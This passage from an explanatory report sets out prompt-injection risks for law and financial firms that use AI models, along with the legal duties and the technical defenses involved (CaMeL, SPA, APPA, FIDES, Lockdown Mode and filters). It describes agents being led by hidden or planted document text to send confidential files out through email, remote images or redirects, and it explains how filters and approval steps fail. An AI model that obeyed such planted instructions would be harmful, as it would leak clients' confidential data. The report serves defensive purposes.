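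Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the exchanges were not confidential, because the privacy policy that users accepted allowed Anthropic to train on their conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He also held, while calling this perhaps a closer question, that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. Because Heppner had acted on his own, the test was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. If his lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent. The documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers.

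Heppner chose to type the information into an AI product, and Rakoff treated that as sharing it with an outsider. A firm whose assistant leaks data after following an attacker's instruction has made no such choice, so the ruling is weak authority on whether the leak waives privilege. It still matters to firms because a product's terms can defeat confidentiality even without an attacker. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* suggests that approved tools in a closed environment may better preserve confidentiality. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that courts may treat business products with confidentiality terms differently. It discusses the decision alongside *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court protected work product a litigant had prepared with AI.

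### What lawyers owe their clients

Rule 1.6(c) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized disclosure of, or access to, client information. A leak is not itself a violation if the lawyer made such efforts. The official comment lists factors for judging whether efforts were reasonable, including the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, the cost of those safeguards, and how much they would interfere with the lawyer's work.

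EchoLeak shows how the test might work in a lawyer's favor. The researchers knew of no setting that would have let a customer prevent the attack, so a firm that had chosen Copilot carefully would have had a good defense. A firm that, late in 2026, gave an agent every client's files and unrestricted email without thinking to limit it would have a much weaker defense, because published warnings make the risk harder to call unforeseeable.

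Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, which according to its comment includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, and before entering client information they must evaluate the risk that others, inside or outside the firm, will gain access to it. If a tool learns from what its users enter, the opinion calls for the client's informed consent, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

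State bars have since built on that opinion, and mostly say that lawyers' existing duties cover AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* states that AI creates no new ethical duties and that the existing ones apply to small and large firms alike, though it acknowledges that their resources differ. A three-lawyer firm that can't build its own testing laboratory can still choose not to connect an agent to its whole document store.

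Rule 5.3 covers supervision of people who aren't lawyers, and states differ in how they apply it to software. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon applies the rule to the company providing the agent and does not treat the agent itself as an assistant. California's guidance says the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise technological agents. Oregon's approach leads a firm to question its vendor, while California's leads it to examine how the system behaves. A firm worried about prompt injection would need to do both, because the vendor knows the model but only the firm knows whose documents the agent reads.

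California is also the most specific about leaks. The State Bar of California says lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without "appropriate safeguards and human review". This clearly covers email, but it is less clear how a lawyer could comply for a route such as a remotely loaded image, which most lawyers wouldn't know existed. The guidance suggests consulting IT or security specialists where necessary. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would also add AI to the binding rules.

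ABA Formal Opinion 483 (2018) requires a lawyer to tell current clients if someone has accessed, or probably accessed, the clients' material confidential information. Insurance may not cover losses from a leak. Bush and Gray report that insurers have begun to ask about AI governance when firms renew their policies, and may exclude AI incidents if a firm has no documented risk assessment.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's codes for England and Wales state the duty more strictly. Paragraph 6.3 requires solicitors and firms to keep current and former clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. It doesn't mention reasonable efforts, although the regulator considers the circumstances when deciding whether to act. National bars in Europe have their own rules, and the code of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe covers cross-border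 work. That code sets no time limit on confidentiality and requires lawyers to hold staff, and anyone else they engage to help provide their services, to the same duty.

Data protection law applies too. Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, a firm must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. These laws cover only information about people, so they may not protect the most valuable secret in a file, such as the highest price a company would offer for a competitor.

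### What regulators expect of financial firms

The main American rule for brokers and investment advisers has the same gap. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended Regulation S-P, its customer privacy rule, in May 2024. Firms must have a written incident response plan and must notify affected customers within 30 days of learning that someone has, or probably has, accessed their sensitive information without authorization. They can skip the notice if an investigation finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. Their service providers must report breaches to them within 72 hours. The SEC set compliance dates of December 3, 2025 for larger firms, such as advisers managing at least $1.5 billion, and June 3, 2026 for the rest.

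This rule would cover a wealth manager whose agent emailed client records to a stranger, but probably not a merger adviser that leaked a client's price limit, because the rule protects customers' personal information. Separate American laws require brokers and advisers to have policies against the misuse of material non-public information, and someone who trades on a stolen deal document may be guilty of insider trading. Neither the policy requirement nor the ban on insider trading requires the firm to tell the client that the document leaked.

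Deadlines that start when a firm becomes aware of a breach, such as the 30-day one, might never start if an assistant leaks the data. A phishing attack often leaves a strange login to find, but an assistant uses an authorized account during a normal working day, so the firm may not notice the leak.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises many banks and insurers, explained in a letter of October 16, 2024 how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI. The letter adds no new requirements. It warns about AI-assisted scams, the large amounts of private data that AI products collect, and dependence on vendors. It suggests that firms consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information, and blocking staff from entering such information into public AI products. Monitoring queries suits direct attacks, in which a person types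 the query. In an indirect attack, the employee's query looks normal, so a monitor would have to watch what the assistant does next.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 17, 2025. It covers all technology failures, so a leak caused by prompt injection falls under it if the effects are serious enough. A firm must send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. DORA also requires yearly tests of the systems that support critical or important functions, and the largest institutions must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. A firm would struggle to justify leaving an AI assistant out of those tests if the assistant is part of such a function.

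DORA goes further than the American rules on vendors. It requires certain terms in firms' technology contracts, and it gives European supervisors direct oversight of the providers they consider critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Supervisors can therefore demand answers from the makers of some office assistants that no single bank could compel. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations, even when only the vendor can repair the flawed software.

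## Which measures reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

A firm can often decide what a vendor's model reads, which files it can open and where it can send data, even though the firm can't change how the model treats instructions. These limits still apply when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But each limit also prevents the assistant from doing something that lawyers or analysts want it to do.

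### Keeping client files out of reach

An assistant that can open only the files of one client matter can leak only from that matter, even if the lawyer using it works on forty. Most firms already file documents by matter, so they have the structure this limit needs. The search software has to apply the limit, because telling the model to stay within the matter would rely on the part of the system that the attacker has deceived.

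This limit would not have helped Northgate, because its board memo and data room belong to the same deal. Northgate needed a separate assistant and store for the data room. The firm could restrict that store to the deal team, as PromptArmor recommends for vLex. A hostile document would then not turn up when a colleague on another matter asked a similar question.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested a related limit on AgentDojo's banking and workplace messaging tasks. The agent ran in a sealed compartment of seL4, a small operating system kernel, and could call only permitted functions. Attacks succeeded in 6–7% of cases, compared with 46–49% without the restriction. The model, GPT-4o mini, is old and easy to fool, but the protection didn't depend on the model. The attacks that still worked presumably misused functions that the task needed.

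The assistant can no longer answer questions that require documents from both sides of a boundary. A partner can't use it to find out what liability cap the firm has accepted in past deals, and an associate can't have it compare the seller's draft with the client's negotiating memo. For the comparison, the firm could allow both documents into one session that can't send anything out.

The firm could also pass answers from the outside store to the main assistant, but a free-text answer may carry the planted instruction. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to restrict these answers by letting the component that reads the outside document return only a value from a fixed list. For a question about whether a supply contract ends when the company is sold, the list might be yes, no and unclear. An attacker could still make the answer false, but couldn't fit an instruction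 into it.

An agent that connects to a document system has to log in, so its passwords and digital keys need their own protection. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault that adds the key to a request only after the request has left the agent. All 16 checks passed. The agent could log in to the right service, its own environment contained no trace of the key, and unrelated servers never received it. The vault doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access a key gives, and even the researchers, who work for the vault's maker, call it necessary rather than sufficient.

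### Screening documents for text that people can't see

Firms have to read outside documents, so they can weaken this condition but seldom remove it. Bush and Gray recommend scanning for white or nearly white type, tiny fonts, text off the page or behind a picture, and instructions in metadata. They also suggest a more general check, in which software draws each page as a person would see it and compares the result with the text stored in the file. Any words that appear only in the stored text are invisible to a reader.

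Legitimate files can fail this test too. A scanned exhibit often has a hidden layer of machine-read text that makes it searchable, and tags for blind readers may contain words that the page doesn't show. Bush and Gray therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to inspect a document, not to reject it. If 2% of Larkfield's 6,000 files raised a false alarm, someone would have to inspect 120 of them, which is tolerable in a merger but not for everyday email. A lawyer can check a single document in a few seconds by selecting all the text or pasting it into a plain text editor.

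Optical character recognition (OCR) goes further, because the model receives only the words that the software reads from a picture of the page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, processes imported Word and PDF files this way. White-on-white text and extremely small type never reach the model, so the company concludes that they cannot influence its answer.

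Thomson Reuters is probably right about filings like the ones in Connecticut, and it limits its claim to "this particular type of prompt injection". But OCR reads every visible word, so the instruction on page 31 of Larkfield's supply agreement, which is in ordinary black type, would reach CoCounsel exactly as the seller wrote it. Thomson Reuters writes that the answer is to make sure a document cannot "talk to the machine behind the reader's back". That assumes a reader has seen the page, but firms buy these tools so that nobody has to read all 6,000 documents.

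OCR has other drawbacks. If the software drops hidden text without reporting it, the firm never learns that its opponent tried to cheat. In Pará, by contrast, the court's software raised an alert and the judge fined the lawyers. OCR can also misread a figure in a poor scan, and it may lose tracked changes and comments that deal lawyers need. Its output may be plain text, and Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models were most likely to obey instructions from web pages when the pages were in that form. A firm would do better to give the model the OCR text and use the comparison to alert a person.

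### Closing the ways out

Closing the outbound channels does the most to prevent theft, because it works however the instruction arrived. In a chat assistant, this means not loading images from outside servers and contacting only addresses on an approved list. The list should name exact addresses rather than trusted companies, since Bing and Teams both forwarded requests to outside servers in the Copilot attacks. Kenney and colleagues also recommend blocking redirects, which can carry sensitive data from an approved address to another one.

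Lockdown Mode combines several of these limits in one ChatGPT setting. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise and other plans, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists other features users lose, including agent mode, images from the web, file downloads and deep research, which compiles long reports from online sources. A lawyer could still upload a contract and ask about it, but couldn't have ChatGPT look up the seller's latest accounts online.

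OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, but a firm that keeps confidential client data in ChatGPT is a good candidate for it. Willison wrote that the mode "looks really good" to him.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that even with the feature on, an instruction in an uploaded file could affect the accuracy of a response. Apps connected to ChatGPT are another weak point because they can have their own network access, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Administrators choose which apps to allow and what each may do. If a firm turns on Lockdown Mode but lets a connected app send email, confidential data could still leave through that app.

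### Asking a person before anything is sent

When a job needs an outbound channel, the usual safeguard is human approval. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, guidance from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends human approval or another robust check for any agent that meets all three conditions.

People tend to approve requests by habit, though, as most of Anthropic's testers did. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to reduce the number of requests. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and asks a person only when it can't establish that an action follows the rules.

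On AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals, or 32 with labels. Microsoft's FIDES design, which also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work, needed 19, and the researchers' own agent, Prudentia, needed about 17.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email containing ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one. That one approval matters much more, because a partner who skims the email before vouching for it also approves any instructions they missed.

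Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks, but they assumed that people would stop every harmful action they were asked about. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven and did little better early in a session, so asking people less often won't by itself make approval reliable. A firm should therefore use approval only in addition to an address list. The approval screen should show the recipient, the full text and any attachments, and mark which of these came from an outside document. Under APPA's rules, an approval covers only the exact action on the screen, so a misled agent can't reuse it for another message.

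### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the documents

CaMeL is a design for agents that need all three conditions, and it aims to stop text in a document from controlling what the agent does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea Willison published in 2023. Girrens and Wang write in *SPA* (2026) that CaMeL uses a "privileged" model, which turns the user's request into a program and never receives the data, and a separate "quarantined" model, which reads the untrusted text but can't change the program.

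Suppose an associate asks the agent to find the clause on closing delays in the seller's draft and email it to the partner on the deal. The privileged model sees only that request, and writes a program with these steps:

1. Open the seller's draft.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the clause on closing delays, and store the answer as X.
3. Email X to the partner.

Conventional software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. An instruction in the draft to send the board memo to the seller may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, so it can at most put something false into X. The program has no step that opens the memo, and nothing in the draft can add one.

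Fixing the steps isn't enough, because outside text can still supply the details. If the associate had asked the agent to email the clause to the contact named in the draft, the seller would have chosen the address. CaMeL attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these records before every action. A rule for email might require that the address come from the user or the firm's own directory, and that the recipient be entitled to read everything in the message. Someone has to write these rules for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on the rules being correct and complete.

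*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, while an undefended agent completed 84%. There were no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, so each job would cost nearly three times as much. Many banks would pay that for an agent that handles payments.

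Agents lose much more usefulness when nobody can know the steps in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) do, and they also include useful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models the paper reports in detail. No attacks succeeded either, but attacks are easy to prevent when an agent completes no tasks.

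CaMeL suits legal work that a model can plan before it opens any documents, such as extracting the change-of-control clause from every contract in a data room. It doesn't suit an investigation into why a subsidiary's accounts don't add up, because each document determines which one to read next. Even in suitable work, the quarantined model can return a false summary. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, also demonstrates side channels, which are indirect ways for data to leak through a program's behavior.

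The good security results for CaMeL and similar designs come from static tests. *Adaptive Evaluation* therefore tested an adaptive attack on a related design, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%. The experiment used only one type of attack on a small model, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

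### What the 2026 successors change

Girrens and Wang's design, SPA, protects agents that keep information from one request to the next. In their example, an agent stores the details of an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. If the account number belongs to an attacker, the agent could pay the attacker even though every step matches the user's request. SPA keeps a label on the stored data and hides the data's content from the planning model.

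No attacks succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several linked requests. But turning on its label checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because SPA blocked sensitive actions determined by outside data. Many ordinary financial tasks, including paying a supplier's invoice, depend on outside data.

APPA is designed to recover some of that lost work. When it blocks an action, it looks for a permitted alternative, such as getting approval or opening a disposable side session that reads the suspect document and returns an answer from a fixed list. It also checks an action before the agent reads anything. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in one step, which a system that checked only what the agent had already read would allow. Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents completed 64–91%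 of their tasks and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those runs put an upper bound of about 0.2% on the attack success rate if they were independent, and a higher one if they weren't.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, which a firm might need for an old document system that offers no other connection. The planning model writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Attackers couldn't add steps to the program, but they could steer the agent into a branch that suited them. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent it to another website.

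These ideas are starting to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes based on that toolkit and on GitHub's coding agent. A firm that builds its own agents can try FIDES now, while one that buys a finished assistant depends on its supplier to add it.

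### What filters and training add

Filters and training don't remove any of the three conditions, but both reduce how often an attack gets far enough to test the other safeguards. AgentDyn compared them with the planning designs. Meta SecAlign is a specially trained model in its own right, and the other rows all use GPT-4o:

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
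|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL (fixed plan) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT (adjustable plan) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The filters ProtectAI and PIGuard blocked nearly all the attacks, but also nearly all the legitimate work, because they couldn't distinguish useful instructions from planted ones. Contracts are full of instructions, so a law firm could easily have the same problem. PromptGuard2 didn't disrupt ordinary work, but it discarded the whole text whenever it detected an attack. A seller with an embarrassing contract in the data room could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to it, so that the buyer's assistant never read the contract. A filter for legal work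 should alert someone when it detects an attack instead of just dropping the document.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance, and Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical approach. The comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign's base model, Llama 3.3, already had an attack success rate of only 12%, while completing just 10% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the attack used in the study.

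A firm can insist on a recent model that has done well in independent tests, though it can't train one itself. This usually reduces the amount of work completed only slightly. Unlike closing an outbound channel, it also makes false summaries less likely.

### What to ask a supplier

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the work between the companies that make models and those that deploy them. Developers keep improving a model's resistance to prompt injection, while deployers can isolate the agent, limit its access and monitor it. A legal software company that builds on someone else's model is a deployer, so naming the model answers only part of a firm's question. Bush and Gray suggest asking how the product separates its own instructions from the documents it reads, and how quickly the supplier repairs reported flaws. More specific questions are harder to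 answer with a slogan:

- When a lawyer asks about one matter, which files can the product open, and can the firm narrow that?
- By what routes can the product, or any service working in the background, contact an outside server? Can the firm switch each one off?
- Does the model receive text that the page doesn't display, and does the product report it?
- Which actions need approval, and what does the person approving them see?
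- Can text in a document change which steps the agent takes?
- After repairing a flaw, will the supplier tell customers how long it was open and check its records for signs that anyone used it against them?

A supplier that only describes its filter has not answered the question about outside servers. The question about records matters because, in some of the Copilot attacks, only Microsoft's servers made the final connection to the attacker. Bush and Gray also recommend contract terms on breach notices, audit rights, subcontractors and compensation for AI incidents. A small firm has little chance of negotiating such terms with Microsoft, but it can choose between products and change their settings.

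### Should lawyers use agents at all?

LLRX argues, partly on the basis of the suppliers' own warnings, that agents as people commonly use them today are often too risky for sensitive legal matters. Anthropic "strongly" advises against using Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to manage sensitive information or take actions involving it. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge. LLRX questions whether lawyers should trust their practice to software that is, in effect, still in public testing. It also cites guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which favors starting with low-risk tasks and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency.

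If client data leaked through a product that Anthropic had advised against using for that purpose, the firm would struggle to show that it had made reasonable efforts to protect the data. More general warnings are weaker evidence against a firm, because a supplier that admits attacks remain possible is describing a risk, and lawyers accept risks whenever they send email. LLRX also writes that the duty of confidentiality is about the result and not the mechanism, but the American rule requires only reasonable efforts.

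LLRX accepts the use of agents for carefully bounded, reversible tasks, preferably with read-only access and no power to send or delete anything unsupervised. Mishcon de Reya gives similar advice and adds that agents should run on machines isolated from the firm's working systems. The remaining disagreement is mainly about urgency. LLRX thinks lawyers can comfortably wait a year or more for the most powerful agents. The case for limited use now is that agents save time on tedious work, and that staff without an approved agent may well find their own.

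LLRX mentions four jobs that vendors promise agents will do, and their risks differ a great deal. An agent that watches court dockets for deadlines needs case numbers and a calendar, so it can run without access to client files, though someone should check the dates. An intake agent reads what strangers write, but all it needs from existing clients' files is a conflict check, which can return a yes or no to the firm's staff and nothing to the applicant. A privilege review agent needs the files but doesn't need a way to send data out, and a lawyer can review its choices before the firm hands anything over.

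An agent that manages a lawyer's inbox reads email from strangers, can see clients' confidential information, and may be able to send and delete messages. Removing any of these abilities makes the agent safer but much less useful. A firm could reasonably use the other three tools now, within those limits, but should not let an inbox agent work unattended.
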